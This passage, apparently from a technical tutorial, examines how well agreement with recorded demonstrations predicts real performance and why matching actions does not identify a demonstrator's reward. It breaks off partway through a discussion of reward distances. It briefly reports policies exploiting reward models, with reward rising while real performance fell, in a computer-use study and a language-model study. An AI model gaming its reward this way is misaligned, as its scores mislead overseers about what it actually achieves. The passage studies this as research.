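The policy that never removes the ventilator is Policy A from the earlier sections. On the record, it looks the same as the policy that removes it an hour late, because both continue ventilation at the hundredth decision, where the record ends. We have to run the policies to see what each does at the next decision.

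### Driving: similar errors, different drivers

In theory, agreement can be a poor guide to performance, but how poor it is in practice depends on the task and the policies. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) measured this for driving in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*. They trained 45 models to steer in the CARLA simulator. The demonstrator was an automated driver that knew the exact positions of all the cars and pedestrians, and it also controlled the throttle and brake during the tests. Each evaluation consisted of 25 trips, and the main results come from a town and weather that the models had not seen in training.

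The table shows how strongly several measures of steering error on recordings correlate with the share of trips completed. A value of 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship.

| Error measured on recordings | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Squared error, front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared error, with disturbances added to the recorded driving | 0.54 |
| Squared error, three cameras | 0.77 |
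| Absolute error, front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice among left, straight and right, front camera | 0.65 |

Changing the recordings helped more than changing the formula. The two extra cameras point 30 degrees to either side, so their images resemble the view from a car that has turned away from the demonstrator's path. The disturbances push the car off course, and the recordings then include the demonstrator's corrections. The performance difference lemma would lead us to expect this improvement, because both changes bring the test closer to the situations that a flawed policy reaches by itself.

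Codevilla and colleagues also examined two models with similar prediction errors. One completed most trips, while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. It had made a large but brief steering error in a turn, which barely affected its average prediction error. This difference in driving performance is too large to be chance, but smaller ones in the same study may be. In the new town, for example, two models with almost identical errors (0.0065 and 0.0066) completed 36% and 56% of trips, which is only 9 and 14 trips.

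The correlation for each measure excludes the half of the models that scored worst on it. This usually weakens a correlation, because it removes the models that fail at everything. It also means that the correlations for different measures come from different sets of models. But an evaluator normally has to choose among reasonably good models, so a correlation among the better half is more relevant.

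The October 2025 follow-up, *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 variants of one driving model on a harder task. The models drove 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres and controlled their speed as well as their steering. The outcome was a driving score, the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Two measures that had done well in 2018 did worse here. The correlation with the driving score was 0.22 for the left, straight or right measure and 0.56 for a measure that counts errors relative to the size of the turn.

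The same study proposes giving more weight to errors when the model's output is uncertain. It runs the model several times on the same input with random parts of the network switched off, and uses the spread of the outputs as the weight. This raised the correlation to 0.69. The researchers also tuned how much each type of error counts, so if they did this on the same 82 models, 0.69 is somewhat too high. On an outdoor course with a radio-controlled car, the ordinary error in steering and speed predicted the driving score better than the weighted error did.

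### Do harder scenarios help?

On the nuScenes recordings, the motion-only network, which has no view of the road, had a smaller path error than the camera-based planner VAD. In *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested both on busier traffic. They rebuilt 800 scenes in CARLA from 100 hours of video at 15 intersections in Beijing, and had each planner drive through a held-out set.

| Planner | Average path error on recordings | Trips completed |
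|---|---|---|
| Motion-only network | 8.36 m | 1% |
| TCP | 2.56 m | 10% |
| UniAD | 1.08 m | 47% |
| MomAD | 0.98 m | 30% |
| VAD | 0.89 m | 35% |

The network that looked best on nuScenes now has by far the largest error, and it also drives worst. The researchers conclude that errors on recordings are still informative if the scenarios are complex enough. This is plausible, because a car that has to turn or yield should not continue as before.

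But the motion-only network's error seems too large for this to be the whole explanation. It was already off by 4.98 metres after one second. A car would have to brake, accelerate or swerve at about 10 metres per second squared, close to its tyres' limit, to end up that far from where its current velocity would take it. A network given the car's speed could have done much better by predicting that the speed would stay the same. Something may have gone wrong with the motion-only network's training or inputs.

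The recordings were also little help in choosing among the better planners. VAD had the smallest error but completed fewer trips than UniAD, which had the largest error of the top three. Across all five planners, lower error tended to go with more completed trips, with a rank correlation of 0.70. For the top three alone the correlation is −0.5, although three planners are far too few to establish a trend. The other cars in these tests follow their recorded paths and don't react to the planner, so the tests leave out some of the consequences of a bad decision.

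### A robot arm that never starts

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) ran the comparison on a physical robot. A low-cost arm had to pick up a green ball placed among two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations and scored 82 trained models on another 25 demonstrations. The score was action error, the average gap between the joint positions commanded by the policy and those commanded by the demonstrator. Cowling compared these scores with the results of 930 rollouts.

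Within each type, models with lower action error tended to succeed more often. But more demonstrations both reduce the error and improve the robot's performance, so error and success would be correlated even if the error gave no information beyond the number of demonstrations. The table compares the observed rank correlation with the one expected from the number of demonstrations alone. A correlation of −1 would mean that the model with the lower error always did better.

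| Policy type | Observed | Expected from the number of demonstrations | Among models with the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle start removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

ACT's correlation of −0.88 is strong, but the number of demonstrations each model had received could have predicted its success equally well. That number serves as a baseline here, as a trivial policy does for an agreement rate, and few studies report such a baseline.

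Across policy types, the relationship was reversed. Among models trained on 200 demonstrations, the types with lower error did worse on the robot, with a rank correlation of +0.90 between error and performance. Diffusion Policy had the lowest error and succeeded in 3 of its 110 rollouts. Part of this reversal comes from the scoring. Each policy outputs a block of future actions, from 24 steps for Diffusion Policy to 100 for ACT, and errors grow with distance into the future, so longer blocks tend to produce higher error. SmolVLA and π0.5, the only types with blocks of equal length, had nearly the same error (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

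Almost all of that gap comes from rollouts in which the arm never left its resting position. This happened in 47% of SmolVLA's rollouts and 96% of Diffusion Policy's, but never with ACT or π0.5. When the arm moved, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%. Among the SmolVLA rollouts where the arm moved, action error predicted success well, with a correlation of −0.81.

No recording of a demonstrator can reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moves eventually. The recordings may even conceal it, because each one begins before the demonstrator moves, and on those frames staying still is the correct answer. On the robot, staying still leaves the arm in the same situation, so the policy stays still again. This failure resembles those of the policy that never removes the ventilator and the braking car in the copycat problem.

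To test this explanation, Cowling removed the idle start from the demonstrations and retrained Diffusion Policy. Success rose from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70, although the error on recordings also rose slightly. Lighting mattered too. The room was dimmer during the rollouts than during the demonstrations, and in brighter light the original Diffusion Policy models started in 16 of 50 rollouts instead of 2 of 50. Recordings made in the original light could not have revealed this sensitivity to lighting either.

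For future work, Cowling suggests showing the policy the opening frames of a held-out demonstration and checking whether its commands would move the arm within the first second. This check doesn't need a robot and might catch a policy that fails to start, but an evaluator has to know about a failure before designing a test for it.

The loss that a policy minimises in training can be an even worse guide to its performance than the error of its actions. SmolVLA and Diffusion Policy learn by removing noise added to demonstrated actions, and their loss measures how well they remove it. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose to between two and five times its starting value during training, while the error of the actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Anyone who stopped training at the lowest held-out loss would have stopped at the first saved version, a tenth of the way through.

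These results all come from one task, one robot arm and one laboratory, so the size of the correlations may not carry over to other robots. The failure to start is a more general problem, because any test set made only of successful demonstrations has the same gap.

### Computer-use agents: a bound and a power law

Agents that operate phones and computers can often complete a task in several ways. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, include this in a formula for how far agreement with recorded steps guarantees success:

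$$P(\text{success}) \ge 1 - H\,C\,(1 - M - \eta).$$

H is the maximum number of steps. M is the average probability that the agent gives to the demonstrated action, which is its expected agreement rate. η is the average probability it gives to other valid actions, which don't count as agreement. C measures how far the agent strays from the record. It is the largest ratio of how often the agent meets a situation at some step to how often that situation occurs in the record.

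Suppose a task has ten steps, M is 90% and C is 1. If the agent chooses valid alternatives another 8% of the time (η), it succeeds at least 1 − 10 × 0.02 = 80% of the time. If its other choices are all wrong, the guarantee drops to zero. If η is 8% but the agent meets some situations twice as often as they appear in the record, so that C is 2, the guarantee is 60%. The formula assumes that the agent never meets a situation missing from the record, which is hard to ensure on live websites.

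Agreement can rise while success falls if η, the probability of choosing a valid alternative to the demonstrated action, changes. In a single-step task, the probability of success is M + η, where M is the probability of choosing the demonstrated action. An agent with M = 20% and η = 70% succeeds 90% of the time. If further training changes M to 40% and η to 10%, its agreement doubles and its success falls to 50%.

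The study also includes a real case in which agreement did not reflect a large difference in performance. Yang and colleagues trained the same base model to imitate recorded steps in two ways, one of which gave extra weight to the part of the output that specifies the action. Agreement with 398 recorded phone steps was 45.7% after ordinary training and 44.5% with the extra weight, a difference of about five steps. When the agents operated a phone themselves, the one trained with the extra weight completed 13.0% of tasks, compared with 5.2% for the one trained ordinarily.

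*OpenCUA* reports more encouraging results. Its offline test, which accepts any of several actions at each step, is a substitute for running agents on real desktop software and requires fewer resources. Agents' scores on this test had a clear positive relationship with the share of tasks they completed within 15 steps.

| Agent | Recorded steps matched | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
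| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

They describe the relationship as a power law, with success proportional to step accuracy raised to some power. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, since an agent that must get n steps in a row right, each with probability p, succeeds with probability pⁿ. The first and last rows of the table imply a power of about 11.5, so success rises as if 11 or 12 steps all had to go right.

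However, the agents complete about four times as many tasks as that simple model predicts. If all 11.5 steps had to match, OpenCUA-32B would succeed only about 7% of the time. Agents can correct some mistakes, and they may take valid actions that the test doesn't list.

### What could reconcile the results

The results in *GUI-Libra* and *OpenCUA* differ less than they first appear to. When Yang and colleagues compared saved versions of their own agents, the correlation between agreement and success was 0.76. The remaining difference could come from the range of agents compared, how each test treats alternative actions, and training on the score itself.

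*OpenCUA* compares agents that complete from 3% to 30% of tasks. An agent that can't find the right button fails both on recordings and on a real desktop, so almost any sensible test would separate the best agents from the worst. Ranking by agreement is less reliable among the top three, where OpenCUA-7B matches more recorded steps than OpenAI's agent but completes fewer tasks. The OpenCUA models had trained on similar recordings, which probably helped them match the recorded steps. In the driving and robot studies too, agreement identifies policies that have learned very little but is much less useful for choosing among the rest.

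A test that accepts several actions per step measures something closer to M + η than to M, so an agent that switches from the demonstrated action to an equally good one keeps its score. When only one action per step is accepted, as in *GUI-Libra*, the same switch lowers the agent's score even though it is just as likely to succeed.

An agent rewarded for matching the demonstrated action can earn more reward by learning the task better, or by giving up valid alternatives in favour of the demonstrator's habits. Yang and colleagues trained agents with this reward using reinforcement learning, and added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model to limit the second effect. Agreement and success correlated at 0.89 among versions trained with the penalty and 0.63 among those trained without it. Without the penalty, the reward kept rising during training while performance on the held-out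 steps and on real tasks got worse.

The difference between 0.89 and 0.63 is weaker evidence than it looks. The published p-values imply about 14 versions in each group. With so few, a gap this large would arise by chance roughly one time in ten even if all the versions were independent, and they aren't, because many are successive stages of the same training run.

Some of the low correlations in this section may also reflect noisy rollouts. If a policy succeeds half the time, the standard error after ten rollouts is 16 percentage points, so two equally good policies can easily score 40% and 60%. An evaluator needs nearly 400 rollouts of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 50% and 60%. Few laboratories can run that many for every design choice, so they will probably keep using recordings to narrow the field. Rollouts are best used on the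 few policies that remain, starting from the resting position, screen or patient condition that the policy will face in use.

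## Why matching the demonstrator's actions does not establish the reward

High agreement is evidence that a policy predicts its demonstrator, and successful rollouts are evidence that it performs well. Both are weaker evidence that a value learner has found what the demonstrator wants, because many different reward functions lead to the same actions.

### A reward of zero fits every demonstration

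A reward function that gives 0 points whatever happens makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's, because every policy has a return of 0. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) use the term "degeneracy" for the wider problem that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal.

The zero reward is the counterpart of a constant policy such as Policy A, which always continues treatment. It is consistent with all 1,000 of the clinician's decisions but contains no information about what the clinician wants. Because it makes all actions equally good, planning software has to break the tie. If the software picks the first action on its list and that action is "continue", the result is Policy A, with its high agreement rate.

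Ng and Russell exclude the zero reward by looking for the reward function under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. The margin is 0 under the zero reward. The rewards also need a cap, because doubling them all would double the margin.

Most later methods instead assume that people choose noisily. The ventilator study, for example, made the probability of an action proportional to e^(αQ). With a reward of zero, that formula makes all actions equally likely, which poorly predicts the behavior of a clinician who continues treatment 95% of the time. Kim and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that constant rewards, the standard example of degeneracy, lose their explanatory power in such models.

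Both methods must still choose among the reward functions that remain. In the ventilator study, equal weights and inferred weights led to almost the same ventilator choices.

### Different rewards, same best policy

Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, describe a less obvious change with the same property, potential shaping. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, and adds the shaping term F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, combine the two changes and define reward functions R_A and R_B as equivalent if

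$$R_B = \lambda R_A + F$$

for some positive λ and some shaping term F with a bounded potential.

To see why equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies, add up the shaping terms along a trajectory, with the usual discounting:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two terms cancel. As the trajectory gets longer, γ^T shrinks to 0 and only −Φ(s₀) is left. The return under R_B is therefore λ times the return under R_A, minus the potential of the starting state. A policy can't influence where it starts, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order. If runs can end, the potential must be 0 in their final states, or the shaping would add more to the return for some endings than for others.

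The ventilator rewards from the first section show how different two equivalent rewards can look. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is −20 while the patient is on the ventilator and 0 after a removal attempt ends the run.

| Event | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| An hour on the ventilator | −1 | +1 |
| Successful removal | +10 | +30 |
| Failed removal | −10 | +10 |

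Shaping raises the return for three hours on the ventilator followed by a successful removal from 4.58 to 24.58, and the return for never removing the ventilator from −10 to 10. Every return rises by 20, so the same treatment is best under both sets of rewards. Yet someone who saw only the shaped rewards might conclude that the clinician likes to keep patients on ventilators. Yu and colleagues' conclusion that doctors want to avoid additional hours is justified only if their seven reward components rule out this kind of shaping.

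The equivalence also depends on the discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, the shaped reward gives 100 for never removing the ventilator and only 30 for successfully removing it immediately. The original reward gives −100 and 10 for the same two outcomes.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that potential shaping is the only addition to the reward that never makes a wrong policy optimal, whatever the environment.

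### When the first choice disappears

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the harmful kind of ambiguity with three states. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the learner infers the order A, C, B. While A is reachable, the learner goes to A, as the user would, so its agreement is perfect and its rollouts succeed. If A becomes unreachable, the learner goes to C, the state the user likes least. In a hospital, A might be the usual sedative and B and C its substitutes, and nobody would notice the error until A ran out.

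These two rewards are not equivalent. If they were, the learner would go to B when A is gone. The demonstrations didn't include a choice between B and C, so they provided no evidence about it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, call the set of rewards that explain the same behaviour the feasible set. They warn that rewards in this set may lead to different policies in a new environment or under new constraints, where an inferred reward is meant to be most useful.

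### What each kind of data leaves open

More data of the same kind may not establish the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data from one environment.

| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Anything that leaves the same actions optimal |
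| The policy of a noisily rational demonstrator | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
| Error-free comparisons of pieces of trajectories | At least the scale, in some environments also the spacing between rewards, and rewards for impossible transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of pieces of trajectories | Only rewards for impossible transitions |
| Choices between gambles over whole trajectories | The scale, shaping that gives all starting states the same potential, and rewards for unreachable transitions |

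A perfect demonstrator never shows how bad the alternatives are, but a noisy one does, because people make small mistakes more often than large ones. For the same reason, noisy comparisons of two trajectories are more informative than error-free ones, which show only which trajectory is better. In the standard noise model, with its noise parameter set to 1, someone who picks the better trajectory 73% of the time values it 1 point more than the other, and someone who picks it 88% of the time values it 2 points more.

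Knowing how patients rank outcomes isn't enough to choose between treatments when the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose patients value full recovery most, then partial recovery, then death. One treatment leads to full recovery 80% of the time and death otherwise, while another always leads to partial recovery. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points, the first treatment is better, because it averages 8 points and the second gives 5. If they are worth 10, 9 and 0, the second is better, although the ranking is the same. Skalse and colleagues caution that the advantage of noisy comparisons relies heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

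How a reward is divided among outcomes matters when the environment changes. Suppose removing the ventilator succeeds 80% of the time on one ward, and the true reward is 10 for success and −10 for failure, for an average of 6. A learned reward of 5 for success and 10 for failure also averages 6, so it predicts the same choices. On a second ward, where removal succeeds only 20% of the time, the true average is −6 but the learned one is 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that if two environments differ in enough states, a reward learned from choices in one can amount to almost any reward in the other. This assumes that rewards may depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

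Demonstrations from the second ward would help. If they showed that the average there is −6, only rewards of 10 for success and −10 for failure would fit both wards. Skalse and colleagues likewise suggest collecting data from several environments, because most kinds of data from a single environment leave similar gaps.

### A planner and a reward

These results assume that the learner knows how people turn their wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their argument has five steps.

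1. Behaviour depends on a reward function and on a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of a person's skill, ignorance and bias. An observer sees neither.
2. For any reward function, some planner produces the observed policy from it. One that produces this policy from every reward function will do. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.
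3. Preferring simple explanations does not exclude absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates a planner and a reward. Every such pair generates the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. Some absurd pairs consist of the policy and a few extra instructions, which puts them among the simplest.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the policy unchanged and adds very little to the program. Any sensible pair therefore has a counterpart of similar simplicity with the opposite reward.
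5. The sensible pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strongly each human bias operates in each situation.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) conclude that a value learner needs normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about people's rewards or rationality that cannot be learned from observing behaviour.

Each row below explains all 1,000 of the clinician's decisions.

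| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Acts the same way whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the clinician's action, 0 for any other |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the clinician's action, 0 for any other |

The rational planner's reward, summed over the record without discounting, is the number of matches with the clinician, so maximising it is the same as maximising the agreement rate. A system that did so would agree with the clinician perfectly but have no guidance wherever the clinician's choice was unknown.

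Choosing the wrong pair can lead to high regret, which is the return a policy loses, under the true reward, compared with the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, for any policy, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. By their second step, we can't rule out that reward function from the person's behaviour.

Watching people in more environments would expose the learner that ranked C above B, but it couldn't distinguish a rational person from an anti-rational person with the opposite reward, because the two would behave identically in every environment.

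The fifth step is the least secure, and Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture. The sensible pair may be very complex without being more complex than the policy. If people act by planning towards goals, the shortest program for their behaviour might work that way too. That would weaken the case for the absurd pairs, but the fourth step would still leave a reversed pair almost as simple as the sensible one.

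### Assuming that people are roughly rational

People routinely infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Researchers using inverse reinforcement learning usually assume that demonstrators are approximately rational, which excludes the anti-rational clinician but not the rational clinician who is rewarded for each of their own actions. Excluding the second clinician requires restricting the reward, for example to a short list of components, as in the ventilator study.

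Assuming the wrong kind of rationality also causes errors. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that doesn't account for people underestimating how long work takes can't infer whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later.

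Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated short-sighted people who could see a small reward nearby but not a larger one further away. A learner that assumed ordinary noisy rationality inferred that the nearby reward was nearly as good as the larger one. In their simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed reward inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

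How accurate the model of human choice has to be is a separate question, and Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give two answers. When actions are continuous, they can construct an arbitrarily small bias that makes the squared error in the inferred reward's parameters more than half the largest possible. But the bias has to be tailored to the recorded actions. Under a further assumption, they prove

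$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big].$$

The left side is the expected squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones. The divergence D_KL on the right measures how far the assumed model's action probabilities are from the person's, and halving that divergence halves the bound. The constant c comes from the further assumption, log-concavity, which roughly means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes them switch to vanilla.

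In Hong and colleagues' tests on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including one test with real human demonstrations, small errors in the human model also caused only small errors in the reward. This is encouraging for the noisy-choice approach, but it doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because Hong and colleagues assume that the right human model would identify a single reward.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. That alone does not rule out the anti-rational explanation, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the person's reward on some of the tasks. Learning the planner sometimes gave better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the method needed a neural network that only approximates planning, and the losses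 from that approximation outweighed the gains from learning the planner.

Known rewards are evidence from outside the demonstrations. Asking people what they want is an obvious way to get them, but interpreting the answers requires assuming that people know what they want and say so, because answering a question is also behaviour.

### Choosing questions that expose a wrong reward

The agreement rate gives every recorded decision the same weight, although many reward functions would lead to the same choice on most of them. For the learner that ranked C above B, we would learn more about its reward by asking where it would go without A than from any number of decisions in which A is available. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, show how to find such questions and form a short exam that any agent can take, which they compare to a driving test.

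They call a policy aligned if it is optimal under the human's reward function. A looser version allows it to lose at most a set amount of return, ε, from any state. Their proof that a short test can verify exact alignment assumes that:

- the tester knows the human's reward function,
- the robot's reward function is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's, with possibly different weights,
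- the robot is rational, so it takes only actions that are optimal under its own reward function.

Take any state s, an action a that is optimal for the human there, and an action b that isn't. Let Φ(s, a) be the list of discounted feature totals to expect after taking a and then following the human's best policy. (This Φ has nothing to do with the potential in shaping.) A robot with weights w′ passes if

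$$w'\cdot\big[\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big] > 0$$

for every such combination. Every policy that is optimal for the robot is then also optimal for the human. The zero reward fails, because it gives 0 rather than a positive number. Many of the conditions follow from others, and removing the redundant ones makes the test short. In a small grid world with a goal worth 50, water worth −50 and a cost of 1 for every ordinary square, only two questions remain. One checks that the robot would rather reach the goal than visit more ordinary squares, and the other that it would rather cross ordinary squares than water.

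A tester who asks only which action the robot would take can't prove exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time it reaches the same state. The tester can also ask about the robot's weights, rewards, expected returns or preferences between trajectories. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing states for action questions in random grid worlds. The best was almost perfectly accurate, while tests that asked about weights or preferences had no errors.

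The approach was also tested in simulated driving, where the tester had to infer the human's reward from preferences. With a simulated human, one test classified every reward function correctly using six questions selected from 100 recorded preferences. A pilot with real people's preferences reached 72% accuracy. That figure needs to be compared with a baseline, because a test that gave every agent the verdict that is correct for the larger group would be right at least half the time.

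Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can verify approximate alignment across infinitely many environments with the same states and reward function. However, the robot must answer each question with its whole policy in an environment the tester designs, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest. The assumption that the robot is rational is harder to satisfy in practice. A policy trained to copy actions may not follow a single reward function across environments, in which case its test answers would be weak evidence about its behavior elsewhere.

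### Reward models that rank well and teach badly

Developers of language models often ask people to pick the better of two answers to a prompt, and train a reward model to give the preferred answer a higher score. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well.

The usual measure of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the same order as people do. Random guessing gets 50%, so an accuracy of 66% is a chance-corrected skill of only 0.32. A reward model that scores every answer 0 has an accuracy of 50% if a coin toss settles ties, and 0% if ties count as errors.

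A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its scores. A model that gives two answers 0.50 and 0.51 is as accurate as one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9, but it provides a much weaker training signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far apart the scores are by reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers that the language model might give to the same prompt. The paper proves a lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the bound tenfold.

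In the most extreme case, training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly is fast. The second model works because it scores one good answer much higher than all the others.

Razin and colleagues tested this on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. A separate, high-quality reward model supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the language model's own answers and answers from a standard dataset. They built a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six.

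| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the language model's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the language model's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers.

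The negative correlations depend partly on including the artificial model. Variance and accuracy on the language model's own answers rank the five trained models in the same order, so it is impossible to tell from those five which matters more. The model that was least accurate on the dataset was the most accurate on the answers it would have to score in training, so accuracy on answers from another source can be misleading.

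High variance is not enough either. In another experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and could fall, as the language model began to exploit their errors. The distance between scores does not matter if the language model instead generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In that case, a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

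## Compare the learned reward with the true one: EPIC, DARD and STARC

A learned reward can explain every demonstration, or rank every pair of answers correctly, and still lead to a bad policy. In a simulated environment, an evaluator can check the learned reward directly against the true one, because whoever built the simulation wrote the true reward down. The evaluator then needs a way to measure the distance between two reward functions.

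The usual method trains a policy on the learned reward and measures the policy's return under the true one. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and point out that it can reject a good reward if the training algorithm can't optimise it, and accept a bad one if the test environment never exposes its errors. One of their examples is a three-by-three grid with a cliff. Two reward functions have the same optimal route if the agent always moves as intended, but if it sometimes slips, only one of them favours a detour away from the edge. Rollouts on a grid without slipping therefore don't reveal the difference.

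A useful distance between reward functions has to ignore both scale and potential shaping. Subtracting one function from the other ignores neither, so it can give a large difference between equivalent rewards.

### EPIC in three steps

The distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020 is EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison.

The first step removes the shaping by putting each reward function into a canonical form:

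$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here s, a and s′ are the start, action and end of one transition. The evaluator draws the states S and S′ and the action A independently at random. The formula takes the reward for a transition, subtracts the average reward for leaving s, adds the discounted average reward for leaving s′, and subtracts a constant.

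This works because the changes in potential cancel. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers the reward for every transition out of s by 1. The average reward for leaving s also falls by 1, so subtracting it cancels the change. Raising the potential of s′ by 1 adds γ to the reward for arriving there and lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by 1. The formula multiplies that average by γ, so these changes cancel too.

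The second step draws transitions from a coverage distribution and calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards across them. Doubling a reward or adding a constant has no effect on a correlation. The third step converts the correlation to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}.$$

Suppose an environment has two states, every move between them is possible, and γ is 0.9. The true reward is 1 for arriving in state 1 and 0 for arriving in state 2. The table compares this reward with three others, weighting every state and every move equally. The shaped copy doubles the true reward and uses a potential of −4 in state 1 and 0 in state 2.

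| | True reward | Doubled and shaped | Negated | Reward for staying put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move from 1 to 1 | 1 | 2.4 | −1 | 1 |
| Move from 1 to 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from 2 to 1 | 1 | −1.6 | −1 | 0 |
| Move from 2 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canonical forms, in the same order | 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 |
| Correlation with the true reward | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
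| EPIC distance | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

The shaped copy seems to penalise the move from state 2 to state 1, which the true reward favours. Its average reward is 3.2 for leaving state 1, −0.8 for leaving state 2 and 1.2 overall. The canonical value of the move is −1.6 + 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.8 − 0.9 × 1.2 = 1, twice the value for the true reward. Without the first step, the correlation would have been −0.37 and the distance 0.83.

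A simpler distance than EPIC is based on the correlation between two rewards' returns over whole episodes. Shaping changes each return by an amount that depends on the starting state, so this distance can treat equivalent rewards as different when episodes start in different states. For one pair of equivalent rewards in a simple simulation, Gleave and colleagues found a distance of 0.56 with this method and an estimated EPIC distance below 0.001. A rough version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in that simulation in 17 seconds, whereas training policies on the same rewards would have taken about four hours.

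### What a small distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits regret. Let π_A be the best policy under the true reward R_A, π_B the best policy under the learned reward R_B, and G_A the expected return under the true reward. Then

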